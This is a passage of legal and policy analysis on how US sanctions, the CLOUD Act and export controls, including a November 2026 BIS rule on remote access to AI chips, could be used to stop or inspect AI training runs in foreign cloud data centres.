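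Letting its software do the work unattended may not exempt the company. In January 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran, OFAC issued *General License H*, which allowed American companies' foreign subsidiaries to trade there. It also allowed the parents to leave shared email, databases and servers available for that trade, if the whole company used those systems and they operated "passively and without human intervention". OFAC described providing them as something its rules would otherwise prohibit, so it evidently thought the prohibition covered automated help. It revoked the licence in June 2018. A cloud control plane does far more for a customer's workload than a shared email server does for a subsidiary's sale of goods.

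Reorganising the company after the order would not work either. Under the Iran regulations, a US parent engages in facilitation if it changes its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can accept business that previously needed the parent's approval, or if it refers business it cannot take itself to a foreign company. The hyperscaler therefore could not give its Irish subsidiary full authority over C's account, or recommend a European competitor to C. A provider that had separated its Irish operation years earlier would be in a better position, which is one attraction of locally operated clouds.

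Facilitation rules require Americans to stop helping, but do not necessarily require Irish technicians to switch anything off. If the parent withdrew its engineers and blocked its software from acting on C's account, the chips might still keep calculating for a while. A run on 16,000 chips would probably not last long without help, since a single fault can halt it. To end the run at a definite time, officials would use IEEPA's power to compel action by ordering the parent to shut the machines down remotely.

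### The Iranian freeze of November 1979

The US government has previously frozen money in American banks' foreign branches within hours. On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In the early hours of 14 November, US officials learned that the acting foreign minister, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, intended to withdraw Iran's money from American banks. President Carter signed an order under IEEPA that morning, and the freeze took effect at 8:10 a.m. Washington time. Banks in New York had not yet opened, but it was 1:10 p.m. in London, where much of the money was.

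The order blocked about $12 billion in Iranian government assets, including more than $5 billion in foreign branches of American banks, mainly in London. As Casey and colleagues record, this was the first emergency declared under IEEPA, so the banks had no earlier case to follow. Their branches nevertheless stopped paying Iran. Iran's central bank sued in London and Paris. The money had been frozen for 14 months when the two governments reached an agreement in January 1981, and no court had yet settled whether the freeze was valid in England or France.

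The timing of the freeze is encouraging for a suspension order, but stopping a cloud workload is harder than freezing a bank account. A bank freezes an account by ignoring the customer's instructions, which a London branch could do as soon as head office telephoned. A training run keeps going unless the cloud provider finds the right machines among many thousands and stops them, and its staff need to know how to do this without damaging other customers' work. The freeze also concerned branches, not subsidiaries. A separate Irish company would have its own directors, who owe their duties to that company and not directly to its American shareholder.

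### Three orders in foreign courts

French directors used a similar argument about a company's own interests in the dispute over Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker with mostly American shareholders. The French lorry company Berliet had ordered trailers to export to China, which was then under a US embargo. The embargo was based on the Trading with the Enemy Act and also covered American-controlled companies abroad. In 1960 a British minister had told Parliament that such companies could not export to China without specific authorisation (Hansard, *Exports to China*). After US officials began to investigate, the American group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the order. Berliet refused to release the company from the contract and threatened to sue.

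Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary for law students, reports that Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, that cancelling the contract could bring damages of more than five million francs, and that more than 600 French workers might lose their jobs. Raoul Massardy, the president of Fruehauf-France, resigned and went to court with the other French directors. The American directors replied that judges had no right to run a company on behalf of its minority.

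In February 1965 the commercial court put a temporary administrator in charge of the company. The Paris appeal court upheld the decision on 22 May, holding that the company's interests came before the personal interests of its majority shareholders. The administrator carried out the contract. The US Treasury accepted that the American owners had lost control and did not punish them for the delivery.

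Customer C could not copy this exactly, because the hyperscaler owns all of its Irish subsidiary, leaving no minority shareholders to object. The case still shows that a foreign court can remove a subsidiary from its parent's control, but that may achieve little for a cloud customer. An administrator could deliver finished trailers without help from Detroit, whereas one in Dublin would take over machines whose management software the American parent still controlled.

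The next major conflict involved several governments. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan restricted American exports for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments disliked the measure but did not call it illegal. On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the restrictions to equipment made abroad by American-owned companies, and to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology, even if they had licensed it before the crisis.

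The European Community protested that the order violated international law. Its lawyers argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns the shares. According to the Institut de Droit International's report, the United States had controlled foreign subsidiaries before, though the practice was controversial, but extending control to unrelated companies through their technology licences was new.

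Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, to a French company for delivery to the Soviet Union. It at first obeyed Reagan's order and told the buyer that it had to respect the American embargo (Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*). The buyer sued in The Hague, where a judge in summary proceedings ordered Sensor to deliver.

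The ruling of 17 September 1982, reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), addressed each ground on which the United States might claim authority. Sensor was a Dutch company, so the United States could not claim authority over it on the basis of nationality. A state may sometimes legislate against conduct abroad that threatens its security or has direct effects at home, but geophones sent from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would have no such effects in the United States.

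An order about AI could be easier to justify under the second part of that reasoning. If US officials could show that Customer A was training a model to attack American computer networks, a court in Dublin would have a better reason to recognise their authority than the court in The Hague had. A general fear that AI research was moving too fast would be a much weaker reason for an order against Customer C, because the harm would be uncertain and many other companies would contribute to it.

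Other European companies received orders from their own governments. Britain told four companies to deliver turbines despite the American rules. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries, and threatened criminal penalties if it did not complete its compressors. The subsidiary delivered them, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American exports. According to accounts from the time, it also lost access to technical data on Dresser's computer in Pittsburgh that it needed for unrelated business. Although the French government could make the subsidiary deliver the compressors, it could not restore that access.

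Reagan lifted the pipeline measures in November 1982. By then the main European allies were bringing them up first in almost every discussion with his Secretary of State, and resolutions calling for repeal were pending in both chambers of Congress. An order against European customers of American clouds would bring similar pressure, probably within days.

The third court case concerned a branch, and the American company still lost. On 8 January 1986 Reagan froze Libyan government property, including deposits in overseas branches of American banks. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank asked for the roughly $131 million it had in the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. Bankers Trust refused because paying would be a crime under US law. The Libyan bank sued in the High Court in London for that money and for about $161 million more that it said Bankers Trust should have moved from New York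 to London just before the freeze.

In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust*, Mr Justice Staughton ruled for the Libyan bank in September 1987. English law governed the London account, and it allows a party to refuse to perform a contract if performance is illegal where it must happen, but not merely because it is illegal in the party's home country. Bankers Trust argued that nobody could pay such a large sum in dollars without using the payment systems in New York. The judge held that the Libyan bank was entitled to payment in London, in cash if necessary. Bankers Trust owed it about $292 million in total and paid after the US Treasury granted a licence.

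The Treasury's licence ended the conflict between the two legal systems, and a similar licence would be the easiest way to resolve a conflict over computing. Without one, an Irish court would have to decide where a cloud provider performs its contract. The chips run in Ireland, but the engineers and some of the software may be in the United States. The provider could argue that its service, unlike a cash payment in London, requires work in the United States. Remote management would then give the company both the means to obey the US order and an excuse to offer the Irish court. Many cloud contracts also let the provider suspend service to comply with the law, although they may not specify which country's law.

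### The European blocking statute

Since 1996 the European Union has had a law meant to stop companies from obeying foreign laws as Sensor first did. Council Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute, forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws, even indirectly. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can claim compensation for losses caused by someone applying them. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the foreign law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

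The ban applies only to laws listed in the annex. The version revised in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, lists eight:

- two statutes on Cuba, the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 and the Helms-Burton Act of 1996;
- four that impose sanctions on Iran, namely the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012, the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 and the Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012;
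- two sets of Treasury regulations, one for Cuba and one for Iran.

That list does not include IEEPA itself or any measure on AI, so it would not cover an order that stopped Customer C's run, even if American officials had copied the order's wording from the Iran regulations. The Commission can add a law to the list without passing a new regulation, but Parliament and the member states' governments have time to object. In 2018 the change took about two months, from early June to 7 August, and a training run might be over in that time.

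If the Commission did add an AI order to the blocking statute, corporate form would matter again. The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American companies, so it would forbid the hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary to obey the order. According to the Commission's guidance, the statute does not cover an American company's EU branch, so a branch could still obey.

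The EU Court of Justice considered how the statute affects a service contract in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Bank Melli is an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, where it bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. The United States reimposed sanctions on the bank on 5 November 2018, and eleven days later Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts with immediate effect. No US official had ordered it to do so, but its parent group had reason to be careful because it earned about half its revenue in the United States.

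A Hamburg court quickly ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the normal notice periods ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which German law allowed without a stated reason. Bank Melli argued that the real reason was the sanctions, and a German appeal court asked the EU court how to treat such a case.

The Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no US authority has issued an instruction. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a court may cancel the termination. The court must consider whether continuing the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. It may also count against the company any failure to ask the Commission for permission to comply.

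A cloud contract is similar enough to a telecom contract that the same reasoning would apply once the annex listed the American order. If the provider stopped C's run an hour after the US government issued the order, it would struggle to hide its motive. But the threat of losing access to the US market would help it argue that continuing was disproportionate, and a hyperscaler's exposure to that market is much greater than Telekom's.

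### China's counter-measures

Customer A's Chinese parent could turn to Chinese law. Rules that China's Ministry of Commerce issued in January 2021 allow it to forbid compliance with a foreign measure that improperly prevents Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. An American order that interrupts a Chinese group's contract with an Irish cloud company fits that description well. If the ministry issues a prohibition, a Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance with the foreign measure can sue them in a Chinese court. Companies facing conflicting legal obligations can apply for an exemption from the prohibition.

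The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further by forbidding any organisation to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and it lets the victims sue for damages. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that describe in more detail how officials may freeze property and restrict trade or investment in response to foreign sanctions.

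These laws threaten what the hyperscaler, its executives and its business partners have in China, but none of them gives Chinese officials power over machines in Dublin. A provider with little property in China might accept that risk, while a group that also sells electronics or advertising to Chinese customers would have more to lose. The lawsuit would also come after the shutdown, so it could make the provider pay damages for obeying the US order but could hardly keep A's chips running.

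### When foreign law forces the company to disobey

Suppose Customer C persuades an Irish judge to order the subsidiary to resume the run from the last checkpoint, while the US order remains in force. The hyperscaler could ask an American court to excuse the subsidiary under the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, which holds that a company should not be punished in the United States for conduct that another government required on its own territory. In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply Venezuelan crude to a competitor because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales.

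American courts apply the foreign compulsion defence narrowly, and a foreign government's approval or encouragement is not enough. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that the conduct at issue was lawful in Britain, but the Supreme Court found no conflict because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. A blocking law may not be enough either. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to dismiss criminal charges over sales to Cuba because the foreign blocking laws the defendants cited had not forced them to sell anything there. An Irish injunction that ordered the subsidiary to restart particular machines, with penalties for refusal, would be much stronger evidence of compulsion.

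Even so, the pipeline affair suggests that the government would resist the compulsion defence during a crisis. Dresser France was under a French requisition order backed by criminal penalties. The Commerce Department punished it anyway, and an official hearing its appeal said that questions of international law were outside his authority. When the company asked a federal court to suspend the punishment, the judge had some doubts about the punishment's legality and took the compulsion defence seriously. He still refused, because he did not want to deny the President a way to influence the Soviet Union while the case continued.

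The defence would also protect only what the Irish order required people to do in Ireland. It might excuse technicians in Dublin who restarted the machines, but it would not excuse an engineer in Seattle who helped them, because Ireland has no authority over work done in Washington state. If the Irish subsidiary needed that engineer to restart C's run, it could win in both courts and still have no lawful way to carry out the Irish judge's order.

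## What the Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act settled

In the Microsoft Ireland case, American courts considered whether an order to a company in Washington state could reach emails stored in a Dublin data centre. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018 (CLOUD Act). The Act lets the government obtain data, which would help it find a training run but not stop one. Critics sometimes describe the Act as a power to switch off cloud services in other countries, but it grants no such power.

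### The warrant for emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. He had found probable cause to believe that somebody was using it for drug trafficking. He issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how investigators obtain customers' data from email and computing companies. It covered every email in the account, as well as address books, pictures, files, log-in records and payment details. The government served it at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

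Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The emails were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. Microsoft's software chose the storage site based on the country that users gave when they signed up, which the company did not verify. According to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could collect data from any of its servers worldwide. Microsoft nevertheless refused to hand over the emails and asked the court to quash (cancel) the part of the warrant that covered them.

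Francis ruled against Microsoft, and Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision. Microsoft and the government then agreed that the court should hold the company in contempt, which ensured that Microsoft could appeal.

### Where the conduct takes place

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The government conceded that the warrant provisions of the 1986 act did not apply abroad, but the parties disagreed about whether enforcing this warrant would count as applying them abroad.

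The government argued that the relevant conduct was disclosure, and that the data's location did not matter because an American company would hand the data over to American officials in the United States. It compared the warrant to a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce documents under its control wherever they are. In 1983 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, had enforced a subpoena for the overseas business records of Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company.

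Microsoft argued that the relevant conduct was the search and seizure of the emails, which would happen in Dublin. An ordinary search warrant authorises officers to search a particular place and generally has no force outside American territory. Microsoft also distinguished a company's own records, as in the Marc Rich case, from private correspondence it stores for others.

On 14 July 2016 the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. The court concluded that Congress had written the warrant provisions mainly to protect the privacy of stored communications. Microsoft, acting as the government's agent, would invade that privacy at the place where it took the emails. Neither the company's American headquarters nor the customer's nationality, which the record did not show, changed this. Investigators could still ask Ireland for help under a legal assistance treaty. Francis had called that process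 cumbersome, but the appeals court did not think inconvenience could change the meaning of the statute.

The Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018. Michael Dreeben, arguing for the government, called the disclosure "classically domestic conduct", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *US Supreme Court Hears Oral Argument on Extraterritorial Reach*. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that something would still have to happen on computers abroad, as another firm, Paul Hastings, reported. Shearman's *The Supreme Court Hears Oral Arguments In United v Microsoft* describes the government's argument that, because Microsoft already possessed the emails, any intrusion on privacy would occur only when it gave them to the police in the United States. Microsoft replied that the whole purpose of the act was to protect stored communications, and that the warrant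 would affect Irish sovereignty.

A suspension order would raise a similar question, because an engineer in Seattle would be shutting down machines in Dublin. On the government's theory, the relevant conduct would be the engineer's work in Seattle. Under the Second Circuit's approach, a judge would first identify the purpose of the statute behind the order, and might then decide that the relevant conduct was the shutdown in Dublin. The government would start with a stronger argument under IEEPA than it had under the 1986 act, because Congress wrote IEEPA to deal with foreign threats and foreign interests in property.

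### How the CLOUD Act ended the case

President Trump signed the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018, 24 days after the argument, as part of a large spending law. The government soon obtained a new warrant for the same emails. On 17 April, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) that the two sides had nothing left to dispute. It set aside the Second Circuit's judgment without deciding where the conduct would have taken place.

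The central provision is a single sentence, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires providers to meet their existing duties to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Under this test, the government must show that the provider controls the data, and the location of the disks no longer matters.

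The CLOUD Act extended the territorial reach of the orders already available to prosecutors under the 1986 act but created no new kind of order, according to DIA's *Přehled U.S. CLOUD Act a U.S. FISA Act a zpřístupňování zákaznických dat* (2026), an overview from the Czech government's digital agency. The agency adds that foreign companies are also covered if they come under US jurisdiction, for example through an American subsidiary. Other countries have similar rules. French courts have long let the police obtain data stored outside France if they can reach it from a computer in France, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Get off my cloud*.

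A company that rents out chips for training is almost certainly a provider under these rules, because the 1986 act covers anyone who offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Section 2713 does not define "control", so it is less clear when a parent company controls data held by a foreign subsidiary. If engineers in Seattle can copy files from the Irish region, as Microsoft's staff could in 2013, a court would probably find that the American parent controls those files. A parent that owned the subsidiary's shares but had no technical access would have a better argument that it lacked control.

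### Objecting on the ground of foreign law

The CLOUD Act also gave providers a procedure for objecting when a demand for a customer's content conflicts with foreign law. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* gives the provider 14 days after it receives the demand to ask a court to quash or modify it. The provider must reasonably believe two things:

- that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States;
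- that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the laws of a "qualifying foreign government".

The court may grant the request only if disclosure would break the foreign law, the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and the interests of justice favour the provider. To decide the last point, the court weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. Until the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand them over.

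A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States under the act and gives providers similar rights to object. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* names the United Kingdom and Australia as countries with agreements. Ireland and the European Union seem to have none, so the hyperscaler could not use this procedure to object that a warrant would break Irish law. It could still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges consider another country's interests. Congress expressly preserved that doctrine for cases outside the new procedure.

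If the three customers' region were in London, the provider could use the procedure for Customers A and C, but not for Customer B, which is American. The customers have no right to use the procedure themselves, and they may not know about the warrant, because a court can forbid the provider to tell them.

A provider that received a suspension order under IEEPA would have less protection than one that received a disclosure demand. It could sue, but it would normally have to stop the workload in the meantime unless a judge granted an injunction. The rule that lets a provider withhold data during a challenge applies only to disclosure demands.

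### Why disclosure is not suspension

The CLOUD Act does not let the government stop a workload. Section 2713 covers only preserving, backing up and disclosing information, and a provider can do all three while the customer's workload keeps running. Investigators often prefer the service to continue, because an interruption would warn the suspect.

The best argument for reading a shutdown power into the law rests on the word "preserve". A provider must "take all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession" when the government asks, even without a judge's approval. The duty lasts 90 days, and the government can extend it for another 90. Developers often delete older checkpoints to save space, so officials might claim that only a halt would protect the evidence.

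That claim is weak because the provider could copy the checkpoints before the customer deleted them. The 1986 act already allows for this in a related situation. When the government demands stored content by subpoena or court order, it can also require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days, so Congress evidently expected providers to preserve evidence by copying it.

The legal standards for a warrant are also poorly suited to an emergency about the pace of AI research. A warrant requires probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime. Customer C has committed no crime, so prosecutors could not get a warrant for its files merely because its model was advancing quickly. If Customer A were training on a stolen model, they probably could get one, but it would only give them a copy of A's files and would not stop the training run.

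The government could still cite the CLOUD Act in defence of a suspension order made under another law. Congress has accepted that an American company may have to act on machines abroad because it controls them, and a hyperscaler's control plane gives it that kind of control over a training run. The provider's lawyers would answer that Congress extended only the duties to preserve, back up and disclose, and could have added a duty to shut down foreign workloads to the same sentence if it had wanted one. A judge would probably care more about the wording of IEEPA, or whichever law the government used for the order.

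### What the data could show about a training run

Before officials can stop a run, they have to know which customer is responsible for it and which machines it uses. The 1986 act gives them several ways to find out, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

| Legal tool | What the government needs | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Authority under a statute, or a grand jury or trial subpoena | Name, address, start date, types of service, session times, network addresses and payment details |
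| Court order | Specific facts showing that the data are relevant to a criminal investigation | Other account records, such as logs of how many chips the customer used |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Stored files, including code, training data and checkpoints |

The government can also use a subpoena or court order for some stored content, but it must then normally notify the customer first.

Even the basic records would reveal a good deal. Few ordinary businesses have cloud bills as large as the $768,000 a day assumed earlier for each of the three Irish runs. The type of service would show that the customer was renting AI chips. Usage logs could help distinguish training from inference, since a training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while the load on a chatbot varies with how many people are using it.

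Officials could learn much more from the stored files. The warrant rules cover material that a customer sends to a provider and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. A model checkpoint seems to fit that description, because the provider's chips produce it from the customer's code and training data. Officials who obtained one could count the model's parameters, test what it could do and compare it with a model reported stolen.

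These tools are designed for investigating particular accounts. To find every large run in every foreign region, officials would be more likely to use IEEPA's power to demand information about transactions. Providers might object that the 1986 act lets the government require customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods. If a court treated an IEEPA demand as a subpoena, officials would get names, services and payments but not detailed usage logs.

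### What encryption would withhold

Encryption could make some of this evidence useless. Computer Weekly describes the CLOUD Act as "encryption neutral", meaning that a provider must hand over what it has but need not break encryption if it lacks the keys. A customer can encrypt its checkpoints and keep the keys on its own hardware. A warrant served on the provider would then yield unreadable checkpoints, but the payment records would still be readable because the provider creates them for its own use.

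Customer-held keys give less protection during a run because chips generally need unencrypted data to compute. Computer Weekly argues that an agency could, in theory, order a provider to collect data during processing. It is uncertain whether an ordinary warrant would go that far. A separate surveillance law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the government compel "technical assistance" from providers. The magazine suggests this assistance could be a software update that secretly copies data out.

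Some customers use confidential computing to reduce this risk. It processes data inside a protected part of the chip that the provider's other software cannot read. Attackers can sometimes work out the data from the chip's power use or tiny differences in timing. Fully homomorphic encryption, a more thorough method, keeps data encrypted even during calculation, but it needs so much extra computing that few people use it.

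None of these methods would protect a customer from a suspension order, because a provider can shut down the machines training a model without reading the model.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026 Computer Weekly sent five questions to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. It asked what technical measures would stop a US order from forcing them to decrypt customers' data, whether an update written in the United States could bypass local controls, and whether they had a British region that could run in complete isolation with only UK-resident staff. Oracle did not reply.

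AWS answered that it had designed its services so that even its own operators could not access customer content, and that the CLOUD Act gave no new authority to make providers decrypt communications. Microsoft pointed to keys that customers hold themselves, and promised to challenge every request for a European public body's or company's data where it had a lawful basis to do so. IBM declined to answer the first question because it thought the question mixed several separate issues.

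Google answered almost entirely about a product that runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google. It wrote that its response to a warrant for data on such a system would be "Inability to Comply". Google was more revealing about its standard cloud. It pushes new code there silently, often several times a day, and engineers in any region may be able to see a customer's project to fix problems. Customers A, B and C use an ordinary region of this cloud.

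Computer Weekly concluded that the companies had in effect admitted that their standard clouds could not keep data beyond the reach of US law. It found no case in which a hyperscaler had permanently defied a final US court order to protect a foreigner's data abroad, but this does not show how often providers hand over such data. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports that, up to June 2025, no request had led AWS to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. That count begins only when AWS started publishing the figure, and AWS has an interest in reassuring its customers. AWS also notes that prosecutors who know that evidence is abroad must get approval from a Justice Department office before seeking an order for it.

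On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats worldwide to defend the CLOUD Act, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. He wrote that misconceptions about the law were leading foreign governments to exclude American companies from sensitive projects. He cited French and EU cloud procurement policies, and pointed to recent discussions in Malaysia as a sign that the concern had spread beyond Europe. Diplomats were to raise the matter with their host governments before 19 December.

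The cable asked diplomats to stress that requests under the act are subject to Justice Department oversight, judicial review and legal safeguards. Rubio contrasted this with China, where he said companies must hand over data "without any effective appeal rights or due process". Mathilde Velliet, a researcher at the Center for Geopolitics, warned that such campaigns could deepen European worries by making American technology companies look close to the Trump administration.

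Rubio's description is broadly accurate for a warrant, which a judge must approve in advance. It would not reassure a government that feared a shutdown, because the President can issue an order under IEEPA without a judge's prior approval.

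## Export controls that follow the chip into a foreign data centre

Export controls also let officials act without a judge's prior approval. Because they attach to the hardware, they can apply even when sanctions law is hard to use because an Irish subsidiary signed the contract. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the government power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In November 2026 BIS added a rule about rented computing in foreign data centres. The rule comes closer than any earlier export control to giving the government power over training runs abroad.

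### How US jurisdiction stays with a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. American items remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. A foreign product is also subject to them if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American parts or, under the foreign direct product rule, if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

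That test makes AI chips subject to the EAR even if they never enter the United States, because their production relies on American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a server builder may ship them straight from Asia to Dublin. BIS applies the test worldwide for advanced chips, and a chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

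BIS can require a licence for three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the item does not move. For example, if an operator in Dublin began using its chips for a forbidden purpose, BIS could call that a transfer.

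Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the user and the use, not on who owns the chip. Whoever carries out the transaction must get any required licence, even if that is an Irish company with no American shareholders or staff. The maximum criminal penalties for a wilful violation are the same as under IEEPA.

European governments rejected this kind of jurisdiction in the 1982 pipeline dispute, and an Irish court might too. But BIS can cut an offender off from future American chips without relying on a foreign court.

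### Letters that bind one company at once

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them in the Federal Register. Several sections of the EAR also let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing that company directly. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish them.

Nvidia has received several such notices. On 26 August 2022 the government told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export any more of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Investors learned of this five days later, and BIS turned the restriction into a general rule that October. In April 2025 officials imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits, and the company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July, Nvidia was telling customers that officials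 had promised to grant licences.

The government reversed itself even faster with chip-design software. In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens requiring licences to sell the software to China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its Chinese sales. BIS withdrew the restrictions 34 days later, on 2 July, during a truce in the trade dispute with China.

BIS can bind a company by letter within a day and release it within weeks. But until the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline, its best-known letters concerned products that companies supplied to customers. The letters to Nvidia stopped future shipments but did not require anyone in China to switch off a chip that had already arrived.

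### Why renting a chip was different from buying one

For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS did not regard rented computing as an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, a Chinese company that rented an H100 in Dublin received the results of a calculation, while the chip stayed in Dublin.

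The distinction became valuable after the United States restricted chip sales to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not explain whether a chip that a Malaysian operator bought and then rented to a Chinese company was "for" that company.

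BIS also began to regulate remote access through licence conditions. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allowed certain chip exports to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. That gave BIS some influence over rented computing, but only where a supplier needed an export licence. Exports to Ireland for an ordinary cloud region generally did not require one.

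The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address the problem more directly by letting BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. BIS could then require a licence to rent out chips even when nothing is shipped or transferred. WilmerHale reports that BIS pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the bill, which had not become law by 18 November 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

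### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, while the public still had 60 days to comment. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security staff. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

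The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, knowing that they are destined for a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP". The requirement also covers related software and technology. An operator cannot avoid it by putting American chips in a foreign-made server, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

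Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a provider crosses it with its 758th H100. The National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware, which reaches the threshold with far fewer units.

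| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

If Customer A's 16,000 chips are H100s, their aggregate TPP is about 253 million, roughly 21 times the threshold. To serve A without a licence, the hyperscaler would have to cut the customer to 757 chips, less than 5% of the current number. A run that takes 60 days on the full cluster would then take about three and a half years, even if the smaller cluster were just as efficient.

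The limit is low by past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. BIS formally repealed that scheme in the November rule.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Hyperscalers build their regions to do much of this, so several European regions might count as one.

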